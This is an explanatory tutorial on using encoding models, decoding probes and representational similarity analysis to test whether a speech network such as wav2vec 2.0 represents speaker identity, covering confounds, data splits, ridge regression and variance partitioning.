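# Testing whether a neural network represents a human-defined property with encoding models and representational similarity analysis

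## What it means to ask whether a network represents a property

Encoding models and representational similarity analysis (RSA) are two methods for testing whether a neural network represents a property that people can label or measure in its inputs. Neuroscientists developed both to study brains, and researchers now apply them to networks that process images, text and speech. With an encoding model, a researcher predicts the numbers inside the network from the human label. With RSA, the researcher compares distances between inputs to see whether those that share the label also lie close together inside the network.

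Speaker identity is a convenient running example because speech datasets usually list who read each recording. It also has practical importance. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Decodability* that a speech model that stores speakers' identities has implications for privacy. Suppose a researcher has a trained speech network and wants to know whether it represents who is speaking.

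### From a recording to activations

The network can be wav2vec 2.0, a speech model from 2020 that was trained on 960 hours of audiobook recordings without transcripts. It processes a recording's waveform in steps called layers. The first layers are convolutional, which means they slide small filters along the sound, and they turn the waveform into a sequence of frames of about 25 milliseconds each. Twelve transformer layers then update every frame using information from the other frames.

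Each transformer layer outputs a list of 768 numbers for each frame, called the layer's activations for that frame. These numbers form a vector, which gives the coordinates of a point in a 768-dimensional space, and different frames give different points.

A property is whatever people can label or measure in the inputs, such as the speaker, the pitch of the voice or the part of speech of the word. A regression needs numbers, so the researcher codes the property as features, which are columns of numbers with one row per input. For speaker identity, Shen and colleagues use one column per speaker, with a 1 in the rows where that person is speaking and a 0 everywhere else. (Much writing on AI also uses "feature" for a unit or direction inside the network, but here it has the older statistical sense of a column the researcher supplies.) Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial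 neural networks*, require by definition that the features come from outside the system under study. Without this requirement, the test would have little point. A match between the network and the list of speakers is a finding because the list existed before the network did.

Researchers test each layer separately, because the answer can differ greatly between layers. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) reports a test of word identity in wav2vec 2.0 and in HuBERT, a similar speech model. Given the activations of the last convolutional layer, a simple classifier could hardly tell words apart. Its accuracy rose steeply in the transformer layers and peaked at a little over 90%, in layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0 and layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT.

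### Three directions of analysis

A small example shows how the methods differ. Anna and Ben each read the same two sentences aloud, and the researcher averages each recording's activations at one layer into a single 768-dimensional vector. Suppose the four vectors could be plotted in two dimensions and formed the corners of a long, thin rectangle. Each long side connects the same person's recordings of the two sentences, and each short side connects Anna's and Ben's recordings of the same sentence.

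A decoding model, which AI researchers mostly call a probe, predicts the property from the activations. Here, it predicts the speaker from a dot. In the picture it does so perfectly, because a line drawn lengthwise down the middle of the rectangle separates Anna's dots from Ben's. The speaker counts as decodable if the same line also works for recordings that weren't used to draw it. The rectangle's thinness doesn't matter, as long as small shifts in the dots' positions don't carry them across the line. Ivanova and colleagues observed in 2021 that the vast majority of probes on artificial networks were decoders, and that a decoder shows whether a property is predictable but ignores every other source of variation in the activations.

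An encoding model predicts activations from a property. Given only the name "Anna", its best prediction for the dot is the midpoint of Anna's long side, half the rectangle's length from each of her two recordings. The speaker's name therefore predicts these activations poorly, even though a decoder can recover it from them without error. If the researcher adds features for the sentence, the predictions match all four corners. Encoding models make it easy to compare speaker and sentence, because both are measured by the share of the variation in the activations that their features account for. Shen and colleagues found a similar gap between decoding and encoding in some layers of wav2vec 2.0, where speaker identity was decodable but added little to the prediction of the activations.

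In its basic form, representational similarity analysis (RSA) involves no fitted mapping in either direction. The researcher makes a table of the distances between all pairs of inputs, called a dissimilarity matrix, and compares it with a second table. The second table can hold the distances that a property predicts, or it can come from another network or a brain. In the thin rectangle, the four dots make six pairs. If speaker identity organised the layer, the two pairs with the same speaker would be close together and the four mixed pairs far apart. But Anna's two dots are a full length apart, as are Ben's, and the shortest distances are between Anna and Ben reading the same sentence, so the distances fit the sentence better than the speaker. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) also lists comparisons between processing stages of the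 same model, and describes the matrix as a record of which distinctions between inputs a representation emphasises and which it plays down.

So for the same four dots, the answer to whether this layer represents the speaker is yes with the decoder, "barely" with the encoding model and no with RSA. The answers differ because the methods measure different things, not because anyone made a mistake.

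### Where the methods came from

Encoding models of this kind were developed in brain imaging. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures a blood-oxygen signal in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. *Encoding and decoding in fMRI* (Naselaris, Kay and colleagues, 2011) explains the approach through an experiment that Kay and co-workers published in 2008. People looked at many black-and-white photographs of natural scenes while a scanner recorded activity in their visual cortex. The researchers described each photograph with a large set of Gabor wavelets, which are small striped patches that vary in position, orientation and fineness. For each voxel, they used linear regression to find the weights that best predicted the measured response from the wavelet values. They then tested the predictions on photographs they had not used to fit the models.

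In a follow-up on the same data, Naselaris and co-workers fitted a second model to every voxel, using labels for the scene's category. Both models predicted well, but for different voxels. The wavelet model did best in early visual areas, and the category model did best at later stages of visual processing.

In 2003, Cox and Savoy had already trained classifiers to decode from voxel activity whether a person was looking at birds, chairs, teapots or garden gnomes. Naselaris and colleagues argue that if the only question is whether a brain region contains any information about a property, it hardly matters in principle whether the model encodes or decodes. The choice matters when someone asks what else the region represents. An encoding model that predicts everything except noise leaves no variation to explain, but even when a decoder recovers one property perfectly, other properties might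 be decoded just as well. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) are more cautious in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, noting that many different sets of features can produce the same predictions, so the success of one set doesn't prove that the region codes those particular features.

RSA was developed for a different problem, which is that a computer model's units have no natural pairing with a brain's voxels. The same problem arises when comparing two people's brains, or scanner data with electrode recordings. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, avoided the pairing by computing a distance between every pair of stimuli within each system. These distances can be compared across systems even when the underlying measurements can't. They demonstrated the method by comparing computational models of widely varying complexity with fMRI responses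 to pictures of objects, recorded in early visual cortex and in a region associated with faces. The idea of matching similarities was already old in psychology. The review *Representational maps in the brain* attributes the method's influence to a comparison across species, which related fMRI data from people to recordings of single neurons in monkeys that had seen pictures of animate and inanimate objects.

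Readers who come to network analysis from this literature need to check whether the network supplies the predictors or the target of the regression. Many brain studies now also involve an artificial network, which usually supplies the predictors, while the brain responses are the target. *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations* (Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, 2019) describes the standard arrangement, in which a weighted combination of the network's units predicts each measured brain response. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) cites encoding models of the entire ventral visual stream, the brain's main pathway for recognising objects, that researchers built in this way from image-recognition networks.

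An encoding model can test whether wav2vec 2.0 represents the speaker by predicting the network's activations from human-made features. Brain studies also report an "encoding model" with a score for a layer, but there a high score means that the layer's activations can be recombined to resemble those of a brain region. In the network study, it means that the layer's activations can be predicted well from who is speaking. Scanner physics, breathing and changes in attention also add noise to an fMRI signal, which limits how well any model can predict it, while a trained network normally returns the same activations every time it receives the same recording.

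### Three senses of "represents"

Each of these methods measures a statistical relation between labels and activations. Whether that relation counts as representation depends on what "representation" means, and the fields that use the word disagree about its meaning. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sort the existing uses into three levels.

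In the weakest sense, a layer represents the speaker if its activations carry information about the speaker, meaning that they depend statistically on who is talking. A person's heart rate represents excitement in this sense. An early layer of the speech network qualifies if its activations differ at all between Anna and Ben, however thoroughly the difference is mixed up with the words. The raw waveform also qualifies. A layer that receives only the recording can keep or lose information about the voice but cannot add any, so speaker identity, in this sense, does not first appear at any layer. The notion is therefore useless for locating where a network computes something. It is the right notion for assessing leaks, since an attacker who obtains stored activations can use any decoder, however powerful.

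The middle level concerns information that the system could use. Baker and colleagues separate two conditions, whether the information is relevant to the system's goals and whether it is in a format that later processing could use. The usual test of format is whether a linear readout, a weighted sum of a layer's activations, can separate Anna from Ben on new sentences. If it can, the information counts as usable because a later stage could compute such a sum in a single step. The retina is the standard contrasting example. Its output contains everything needed to tell a face from a house, but no simple readout can recover the difference until several stages of visual processing have reformatted the signal.

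A property can be easy to read from a layer without being relevant to the network's task. For example, a network that transcribes speech has to produce the same words whoever is talking, and the speaker's voice may be easy to read from one of its layers even if it doesn't help the transcript. The linear test is also a convention. Ivanova and colleagues note that most steps between layers in language networks are nonlinear, so a linear probe may give a wrong estimate of what the next layer can extract.

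Baker and colleagues place both linear decoding and RSA at this middle level. By the same reasoning, a linear encoding model belongs there too, because it succeeds only where the activations vary with the property in a simple way, and fitting it doesn't test how the rest of the network uses those activations.

At the third level, activations represent the speaker only if the network uses the information about the speaker, meaning that the information causally affects later computation or the output. Suppose a researcher takes a network trained to identify speakers and, in one layer, replaces the activity that marks a voice as Anna's with the activity that marks it as Ben's. If the output changes from "Anna" to "Ben", the layer represents the speaker in this sense. An output that stays "Anna" is evidence against this, however well a probe performed. A well-known parallel in neuroscience is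 that interventions on neurons in a monkey's middle temporal area change the animal's decisions about which way a field of dots is moving.

Baker and colleagues argue that the later levels are not necessarily more correct than the earlier ones, and that different levels suit different research. An engineer who wants to turn a transcription network into a speaker recogniser needs information about the speaker in a usable format, whether or not the original network relied on it. Someone trying to explain why the transcripts go wrong for certain voices needs to know whether the network uses that information. The strict sense also has a weakness, because we can know that activity has a causal role without knowing what it represents. Biologists have known for decades that activity in a frog's optic tectum drives it to snap at prey, but they still argue over whether that activity represents food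 or merely small moving objects.

Other writers use the word only in the strict sense. For Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, calling a pattern of activity a representation implies that downstream neurons use the information in a way that contributes to behaviour. Kriegeskorte, also a co-author of *Use and usability*, helped to found RSA, but by the standard of his 2019 review, RSA alone cannot establish a representation. Many researchers seem to accept this gap between what they mean by representation and what their methods show. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which level they had in mind when they thought about representations and which level they published at. In this small, informal poll, some visitors thought in terms of causal use but published on usability, and nobody reported publishing at a higher level than the one they had in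 mind.

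## Choosing the inputs, coding the property and splitting the data

Before fitting any model to test whether wav2vec 2.0 represents who is speaking, a researcher has to choose the recordings and activations, code the speaker's identity as numbers, and set aside some recordings for testing. Each decision affects what a good score would mean, and some can reverse the result.

### Coding the speaker

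The simplest coding is the one from the previous section, with a column for each speaker. Statisticians call it one-hot coding. Shen and colleagues used the 100-hour training set of LibriSpeech, a public corpus of audiobook readings. It holds 28,539 recordings by 251 people, according to *Privacy-Preserving Speech Representation Learning using Vector Quantization* (2022), so the coding needs 251 columns. Given only these columns, a linear encoding model predicts each person's average activations, as it did for Anna. A good score shows that the activations differ between these 251 people, but it doesn't show why. The cause could be a deeper voice, a different microphone or a different book.

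One-hot labels cannot predict anything about a speaker absent from training, because a 252nd speaker has no column and therefore no learned average. They also make every pair of speakers equally different, since the distance between two speakers' one-hot rows is always √2, however similar their voices are.

Measured voice qualities such as pitch, loudness and formants (the resonances of the vocal tract) avoid both problems, because they have values for any speaker and similar voices get similar values. A model that predicts activations from them can be tested on new speakers, and success supports a more specific claim, for instance that the activations vary with pitch. But a few measurements may not be enough to identify a speaker. Shen and colleagues computed 25 acoustic measures on windows of about 20 milliseconds, and a linear classifier given these measures identified the right speaker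 only 6.1% of the time, compared with 0.4% for always guessing the most common one. A layer's activations may therefore differ greatly between speakers even if such features predict them poorly.

Longer stretches of sound hold more information about the speaker. In *Analyzing Speaker Information in Self-Supervised Models to Improve Zero-Resource Speech Processing*, van Niekerk, Nortje and colleagues (2021) averaged a standard description of the sound spectrum over each recording and identified the correct speaker, out of 40, for 59.8% of recordings. This percentage isn't directly comparable with that of Shen and colleagues, who used different measures and a different number of speakers, but averaging probably accounts for much of the gap.

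A third option is to use features from a speaker-recognition system, which turns recordings into vectors that lie close together when the speaker is the same. *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2025) used clusters of i-vectors, an older statistical type of speaker vector, to find units associated with speaker information. Speaker vectors work for new speakers and capture far more of a voice than pitch does, but nobody can say what each column measures. A good fit shows that the network shares information with the recogniser, which can include anything the recogniser used to tell people apart.

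The number of columns also affects the results. Shen and colleagues coded each word as a vector of 100 numbers. When they compressed it to 25, the word features kept about 57% of their contribution to predicting wav2vec 2.0's activations, and at 10 they kept about 29%. A comparison of 251 speaker columns with 25 acoustic columns therefore partly reflects the difference in column count. Shen and colleagues trust comparisons of the same features across networks more than rankings of different features within one network.

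### Confounds and crossed designs

Speakers differ in sex, pitch, formants and accent, and in most corpora they also differ in microphone and recording session. Any of these can be a confound, a property that varies with the one being tested and could produce the same result. Whether pitch is a confound depends on the claim. It isn't one if the concern is privacy, because any cue that identifies a person is then relevant. But a claim that a layer represents individuals requires showing that the layer separates people of the same sex with similar voices. The microphone is a confound for either claim because it isn't part of the person.

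Recording equipment can visibly affect a network's activations. Elbanna (2023), in *Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans*, extracted HuBERT activations for 599 speakers from three corpora, all with fairly clean backgrounds. Speakers from the same corpus tended to cluster together, which Elbanna tentatively attributed to the microphone setup. When corpora are pooled like this, part of the apparent difference between speakers from different corpora comes from the corpora themselves.

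A less obvious confound in LibriSpeech is that different speakers usually read different books, so the words themselves can help identify the speaker. Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation*. They transcribed the recordings automatically and synthesised speech from the transcripts, which kept the words but removed the original voices. A speaker recogniser trained on this synthetic speech had an equal error rate of 34.8%, compared with 50% for guessing and 0.4% for a recogniser on the original recordings. The equal error rate is the rate at which false matches and missed matches are equally common. The easiest speaker to identify was reading *The Theory of the Leisure Class*.

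In a second test on the original recordings, Franzreb and colleagues gave the recogniser only the sequence of phones, the individual speech sounds, without their durations. The error rate was 30.4%, compared with 42.1% on EdAcc, a corpus of spontaneous conversations. Some of the difference may arise because the recogniser used on EdAcc had been trained only on LibriSpeech. An earlier evaluation with a smaller recogniser had found an error rate of 48.2% on synthesised speech, close to guessing, so a weak test can miss a confound that a stronger one reveals. In the codings above, a one-hot column for a LibriSpeech speaker can therefore capture effects of the book that speaker read aloud, and a vector from a speaker recogniser may contain traces of vocabulary.

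The best remedy is to design the recordings so that the confounds don't differ between the speakers. Suppose Anna and Ben both speak English and Cantonese, and both come to the studio on two days, with a different microphone each day.

| | English, day 1 | English, day 2 | Cantonese, day 1 | Cantonese, day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | sentences 1 and 2 | sentences 1 and 2 | sentences 3 and 4 | sentences 3 and 4 |
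| Ben | sentences 1 and 2 | sentences 1 and 2 | sentences 3 and 4 | sentences 3 and 4 |

In each column, Anna and Ben say the same sentences in the same language into the same microphone. This is a crossed design, in which every speaker appears under every condition. A decoder trained on the first column can't use the microphone or the words to separate Anna from Ben. It might still separate them by the effects of a cold Anna had on day 1, but testing it on the last column would reveal that. In the worst case, Anna would appear only in the first column and Ben only in the last, and no analysis of the labels could separate the speaker from the language or the day.

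Elbanna used real corpora of this kind. One had ten bilingual speakers of English and Cantonese. Classifiers trained on one language identified the speakers less accurately in the other, and accuracy dropped most for the final layers of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and a related network, Data2Vec. Part of what looked like speaker information in those layers therefore depended on the language. A second corpus had 7,000 recordings of 20 people saying 10 Bangla sentences in 7 emotions, five times each. In two-dimensional plots, the final layers grouped these recordings by sentence, regardless of speaker.

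Speaker recognition researchers have long recorded the same people with different equipment. *The IBM 2016 Speaker Recognition System* (2016) describes conditions from a 2010 evaluation by the US standards agency NIST, in which a system first received a person's speech through an interview microphone. The system then had to recognise that person through the same type of microphone, a different type, a telephone or a microphone elsewhere in the room.

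Sex and accent can't be handled this way, because they are the same in all of Anna's recordings. The researcher needs many speakers of each sex and has to check whether the result holds among women and among men separately, which requires labels. *Beyond EER* (2026), an evaluation of systems that disguise voices, used recordings from the Mixer corpora because they come with each speaker's sex, age group and native language. The groups were still uneven, and one of its test sets was 73% female and had no young speakers.

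Researchers often can't add recordings to an existing corpus. They can instead compare only speakers who match on a known confound, or make new inputs from the existing recordings. *Speaker and Language Change Detection using Wav2vec2 and Whisper* (2023) did the latter. It trained wav2vec 2.0 to detect speaker changes in recordings spliced together from different people. Each splice also joined two different recording conditions, so as a control the study spliced together random segments from the same person and counted how often the network falsely detected a speaker change.

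Elbanna played recordings backwards, which destroys the order of the speech sounds but keeps the frequencies. Classifiers trained on forward speech were less accurate on reversed speech with wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, but accuracy barely changed with several other networks. Researchers can also control for a measured confound statistically. *A predictive learning model can simulate temporal dynamics and context effects* (2024) regressed amplitude and pitch out of a speech network's activations before decoding phones.

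### Which activations to take

The choice of layer can reverse the conclusion. Elbanna tested a version of wav2vec 2.0 with 24 transformer layers on VoxCeleb, a corpus of celebrity interviews. Accuracy at identifying speakers peaked at the fourth layer and then declined, and the final layer did worse than a plain spectrogram. In the 12-layer version, Shen and colleagues found the highest accuracy in the final layer, 94.5%, against 43.7% in the lowest layer they tested. A researcher who looked only at the final layer would have reached opposite conclusions in the two cases. The two studies differ in network size, corpus and how they summarised each recording, so we can't tell which difference caused the reversal.

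The choice of time frame matters too. *Silence is Sweeter Than Speech* (Feng, Hsu and Lee, 2022) added a stretch of silence to the beginning or end of VoxCeleb recordings, ran them through HuBERT and trained a separate speaker classifier on the activations from each segment. The silent segment scored highest, with 49.9% when it was at the beginning and 53.6% when it was at the end, while the segments with speech scored between 34% and 43%. The added silence contains no voice, so any speaker information in its activations must come from other frames through the transformer layers.

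Many studies, including one by Shen and colleagues, routinely drop silent frames. In a network like HuBERT, this removes some of the frames from which the speaker is easiest to identify. For text networks, researchers must similarly choose which tokens to include, where tokens are the words or pieces of words that the network processes.

Researchers can analyse a network's activations for single frames or average them over the whole recording. Averaging emphasises information about the speaker, because the speaker stays the same throughout while the speech sounds change and partly cancel out. Van Niekerk and colleagues showed this with contrastive predictive coding (CPC), a speech network trained to pick out the true continuation of a recording. When they averaged its activations over each recording and matched the recording to the nearest speaker, 95.8% of the matches were correct.

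For an encoding model, the effect on explained variance can be large. Suppose differences between speakers make up a share *s* of the variance in single frames and everything else varies independently from frame to frame. After averaging *n* frames, the speakers' share becomes

s / (s + (1 − s)/n).

If speakers account for 10% of the variance between frames, they account for about 69% after averaging 20 independent frames, even though the network hasn't changed. Real frames aren't independent, so the actual rise is smaller. The speaker can therefore explain most of the variance between averaged recordings but not between the frames that the network processes.

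The last step before fitting is usually to standardise the activations by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. Standardising each of the 768 units across all training recordings gives the units equal weight and keeps the differences between speakers. Standardising within each recording removes the recording's average activation, which carried the information about the speaker. When van Niekerk and colleagues standardised CPC's activations within each recording, a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the speaker fell from 93.4% to 14.8%, while accuracy for phones rose slightly. The accuracy of a classifier with one hidden layer fell only from 99.5% to 89.0%, so information about the speaker was still in the activations, in a form that linear methods mostly fail to detect.

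### What to hold out

Fitted models need to be tested on data that wasn't used to fit them, since a decoder with hundreds of weights per speaker can pick up chance patterns in the training recordings. The choice of test data limits what the researcher can claim. Kriegeskorte and Douglas distinguish new measurements of the same stimuli, new stimuli of the same kind, and stimuli from a different population. A decoder trained to tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog would succeed even on signals from the retina, because any two images produce different responses there. To claim that a brain region separates cats from dogs, the researcher has to test the decoder on photographs of other cats and dogs.

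A trained network has no measurement noise, so the nearest equivalent to testing on new measurements is to hold out some frames of a recording and train on the others. Success then shows only that the model can recognise recordings it has partly seen. Holding out whole recordings is stricter, but a speaker's other recordings may share the same book and microphone. Keeping each sentence on one side of the split prevents the model from using memorised wording, and keeping each session on one side prevents it from using the sound of the room or a cold the speaker had that day. Of these tests, only holding out speakers supports a claim about voices in general.

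Shen and colleagues split their data at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, with every speaker in both sets. They took up to 15 frames from each recording, about eight on average, but don't state whether frames from the same recording could be in both sets. If they could, nearly every test frame came from a recording that also had frames in the training set. This would hardly matter for the one-hot columns, because each speaker has over a hundred recordings and no single recording changes the speaker's average much. It could matter more for a decoder, which has more freedom to learn what is peculiar to a recording.

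A test leaks when the training data contain near-copies of its inputs. In *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025), Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind measured how much leakage distorts results in electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They examined a popular dataset in which ten people saw 72 images, 72 times each, from six categories such as human faces and fruit. In at least 18 of 19 papers that used the dataset, researchers tested their decoders on responses to images that were also in the training data.

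Kilgallen and colleagues rebuilt eight of the published decoders and tested each trained model on new responses to the training images and on responses to images it had not been trained on. Accuracy was between 4.5 and 7.9 percentage points higher on the familiar images. (The paper's abstract gives 7.4 as the upper figure, but its results table gives a higher one.) The worst-affected model scored 51.3% on familiar images and 43.3% on new ones. Guessing would give about 17%, so the categories can be decoded, but reusing training images in the test exaggerated the accuracy. It also exaggerated progress, because the gap grew by about 0.26 points for every extra point of accuracy on familiar images.

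A second experiment shows that a leak can produce above-chance accuracy even when the classes share no property. Kilgallen and colleagues sorted the images into 12 groups, each with one image from every category, so that the members of a group had nothing in common. The same model picked the right group 19.5% of the time on familiar images and 8.5% on new ones, where chance is about 8.3%. It had learned individual images together with their arbitrary labels. These figures don't carry over to speech networks, since EEG responses are noisy and two frames of a recording aren't repeats of one input. But a decoder trained on some frames of a recording and tested on the rest could have the same problem.

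The solution is to split the data by group. Kilgallen and colleagues recommend keeping all responses to an image on the same side of the split and rotating the images so that each appears in the test set exactly once. For speech, the group could be the recording, the sentence or the session, depending on the claim. The means for standardising and the choice of the best layer should come from the training data only. Five of the seven papers whose models Kilgallen and colleagues rebuilt chose their settings using the test scores, which favours whichever model gains most from the leak.

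Grouping requires knowing which recordings belong together. *VoxSRC 2019* (2019) reports that about 10% of the test comparisons in the first VoxCeleb speaker recognition challenge used two clips from the same video, and that the organisers decided to exclude such pairs in future. *The People's Speech* (2021) describes a large corpus of internet recordings that was published without a split, because it could not be ruled out that the same speaker or a duplicate upload would land on both sides. The paper suggests using speaker vectors to search for overlaps.

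Holding out speakers limits how speaker identity can be coded. With pitch measurements or speaker vectors, an encoding model can train on 200 of LibriSpeech's speakers and predict the activations for the other 51, which one-hot columns don't allow. A decoder can't identify a speaker who wasn't in its training data, but it can classify whether two recordings come from the same person. There is some evidence that speaker information generalises to new speakers. *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* (2023) identified directions in the activations along which speakers differ and removed them from the activations for new speakers. This removed about as much speaker information as subtracting each recording's average.

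## Fitting an encoding model and measuring what a property adds

Once the recordings are split, the researcher has two tables for the training data, each with one row per frame. The table of activations, X, has a column for each of the layer's 768 units. The table of features, Y, has a column for each speaker or acoustic measure. A linear encoding model relates the two:

X = YB + E

B is a table of weights, with one row per feature and one column per unit. To predict unit 5's activation for a frame, the model multiplies each of the frame's feature values by the matching weight in column 5 of B and adds up the products. E holds the errors, which are the actual activations minus the predicted ones. (Brain-imaging papers often reverse the letters and use X for the features.) To keep the formulas short, we assume the researcher has already subtracted each unit's training average from X, so each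 prediction is a departure from that average.

### Ridge regression

Ordinary regression chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. These weights become unstable when features are correlated. If two columns measure loudness in nearly the same way, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give almost the same predictions as weights of 50 and −49, so small amounts of noise in the training data determine which are chosen. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* (Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues, 2022) adds that when one feature is an exact sum of others, or when there are more features than rows, infinitely many sets of weights fit equally well, and most of them predict new data badly.

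Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights. It minimises

‖X − YB‖² + λ‖B‖²,

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squares of all the entries and λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to B to zero gives (YᵀY + λI)B = YᵀX, and therefore

B = (YᵀY + λI)⁻¹YᵀX.

Yᵀ is Y with its rows and columns swapped. The product YᵀX measures how strongly each feature is associated with each unit across the training frames, and YᵀY does the same for each pair of features. Multiplying by the inverse corrects for the overlap between features. I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so λI adds λ to each diagonal entry of YᵀY. This guarantees that the inverse exists and keeps it from amplifying small chance variations in the training data.

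With one-hot speaker columns, no frame has two speakers, so YᵀY is a diagonal matrix of the number of frames per speaker. Anna's row of YᵀX is the sum of the activations over her frames. If she has *n* frames, her weights are that sum divided by *n* + λ, which equals her average activations multiplied by *n*/(*n* + λ). With λ = 100 and 900 frames, the model predicts 90% of Anna's departure from the overall average. With 25 frames it predicts only 20%, which guards against the larger chance error in an average of so few frames.

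Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that the penalty amounts to assuming in advance that the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero. They also warn against reading the weights as measures of importance, because each weight depends on the penalty and on which other features are in the model. The rest of the analysis therefore compares how well different models predict.

The researcher chooses λ by cross-validation within the training data. One common procedure divides the training recordings into five groups, fits the model on four of them with a candidate λ, and scores it on the fifth, repeating until each group has been scored once. The researcher then picks the λ with the best average score and refits the model on all the training recordings. As in the main split, frames from one recording should stay in the same group. Dupré la Tour and colleagues likewise kept consecutive brain scans together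 when they chose their penalties.

Shen and colleagues tried nine values of λ, the powers of ten from 0.001 to 100,000, and repeated the search each time they removed a set of features. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, also tuned the penalty separately for each subset of their features. If λ stayed fixed, the drop after a removal would reflect both the loss of the property and a penalty that no longer suits the remaining features.

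### Scoring one unit and a whole layer

The score for one unit compares the model's errors on the test frames with the errors from always predicting the unit's average:

R² = 1 − Σ(x − x̂)² / Σ(x − x̄)²

Here x is the unit's activation on a test frame, x̂ is the prediction and x̄ is the unit's average over the test frames. Perfect predictions score 1 and predicting the average every time scores 0. A negative score means the predictions are worse than predicting the average, often because the model has fitted chance patterns in the training data. Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out that R² is strictly a share of explained variance only for regression without a penalty, on its own training data, though researchers use the same phrase for held-out data.

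Some studies report a squared correlation instead. A correlation is unaffected by errors of scale, so predictions that are all ten times too large can still correlate perfectly with the activations. On the same test data, the squared correlation is therefore never lower than R² and can be much higher. Squaring also removes the sign, so correlations of −0.1 and 0.1 give the same value.

A layer has 768 units, and there are two common ways to combine their scores. One is to add up the squared errors of all units and divide by the total variation of all units:

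R²(layer) = 1 − Σⱼ SSresⱼ / Σⱼ SStotⱼ

SSresⱼ and SStotⱼ are the two sums from the previous formula for unit *j*. This pooled score is an average of the units' R² values, weighted by each unit's share of the layer's total variance. Suppose one unit in a ten-unit layer has a variance of 100 and an R² of 0.80, while the other nine each have a variance of 1 and an R² of 0.10. The pooled score is (80 + 0.9)/109, or about 0.74, although the features hardly predict nine of the ten units.

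If the researcher first standardises every unit, all units count equally and the score falls to 0.17. Whether the pooled or the standardised score is better depends on the question. The pooled score describes the cloud of activations at its original scale, so long distances count for more. The standardised score describes the average unit, but it gives a unit that barely varies as much influence as any other. The choice also affects the fit, because a single λ chosen by the pooled score will suit the high-variance unit. A histogram of all the units' R² values avoids some of this problem, since in this example neither 0.74 nor 0.17 is close to every unit's score.

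### Unique and shared contributions

Speaker identity and acoustics overlap because people differ in pitch and formants. To find out what each adds, the researcher fits three models to the same activations: one with the speaker columns, one with the acoustic columns, and one with both. Suppose the scores on held-out recordings are as follows:

| Features in the model | R² | Unexplained variance |
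|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Acoustics | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Speaker and acoustics | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The unique contribution of a feature set is the R² lost when the full model is refit without it. Without the speaker columns, R² drops from 0.50 to 0.46, so speaker identity adds 0.04. Without the acoustic columns, it drops to 0.30, so acoustics add 0.20. The two sets share the remaining 0.26 (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.20). Statisticians call this variance partitioning. Shen and colleagues report unique contributions as increases in unexplained variance, which in this example would rise from 0.50 to 0.54 without the speaker columns.

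The shared 0.26 is variance that either feature set could predict without the other. If Anna's voice is higher than Ben's and a unit is more active for high voices, the speaker columns and the pitch column both predict the difference between the unit's average activity for Anna and for Ben. The researcher can attribute the shared variance to speaker-related acoustics, but these scores don't show whether the unit responds to pitch, to Anna as an individual or to something else that differs between the two voices.

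Any rule for dividing the shared part is a convention. Adding the speaker columns first gives 0.30 to the speaker and 0.20 to acoustics, while adding the acoustic columns first gives 0.04 to the speaker and 0.46 to acoustics. Averaging over the two orders, as Shapley values do, gives 0.17 to the speaker and 0.33 to acoustics. *ICON decomposition* (2026), a method for finding the concepts a network relies on, assigns shared variance to the variables with the largest weights. The paper defends this as a way to reduce false alarms when screening many concepts, and acknowledges that the data don't determine the division.

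The unique 0.04 is what the speaker columns predict beyond these particular acoustic measures. It can't be speaker information beyond acoustics in general, because wav2vec 2.0 receives information about the speaker only through the sound. Measures taken over 20 milliseconds miss much of the voice, while the transformer layers can use the whole recording.

A small unique contribution also doesn't show that a property hardly matters, since two feature sets that carry the same information will both have unique contributions near zero. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (Kolling and Toneva, 2026) gives an example close to this extreme. It predicted the fMRI responses of people listening to stories from either the activations of the language model LLaMA2-7B or ratings of each word on 65 properties of its meaning. Predictions from the activations alone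 had a squared correlation of 0.039 with the responses, and predictions from the ratings alone had 0.028. Using both also gave 0.039. The ratings' unique contribution was only 0.0007 because the activations also predicted almost everything that the ratings did.

Kolling and Toneva then removed the rated properties themselves. For the 20 properties with the largest individual effects on the shared part, the losses from removing each one separately added up to 17% of it, but removing all 20 at once reduced it by 27%. When only one property is removed, correlated properties can still account for part of what it explained. Removing pitch, formants and the other acoustic measures one at a time would probably underestimate the contribution of acoustics in the same way.

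The shared part can be negative, as *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) notes in its analysis of networks that control robots. Suppose a unit tracks how high a voice is compared with that speaker's usual pitch. The speaker columns alone explain none of the unit's variance, because its average is zero for every speaker. If half of the variance in pitch lies between speakers and half within them, pitch alone has an R² of 0.50. Pitch and the speaker columns together predict the unit perfectly, because the speaker columns give the model the usual pitch it has to subtract. The shared part is then 0 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.50. Statisticians call this suppression, and because of it the shared part isn't always an amount of variance. On held-out data, small negative values also arise because adding useless features makes predictions slightly worse.

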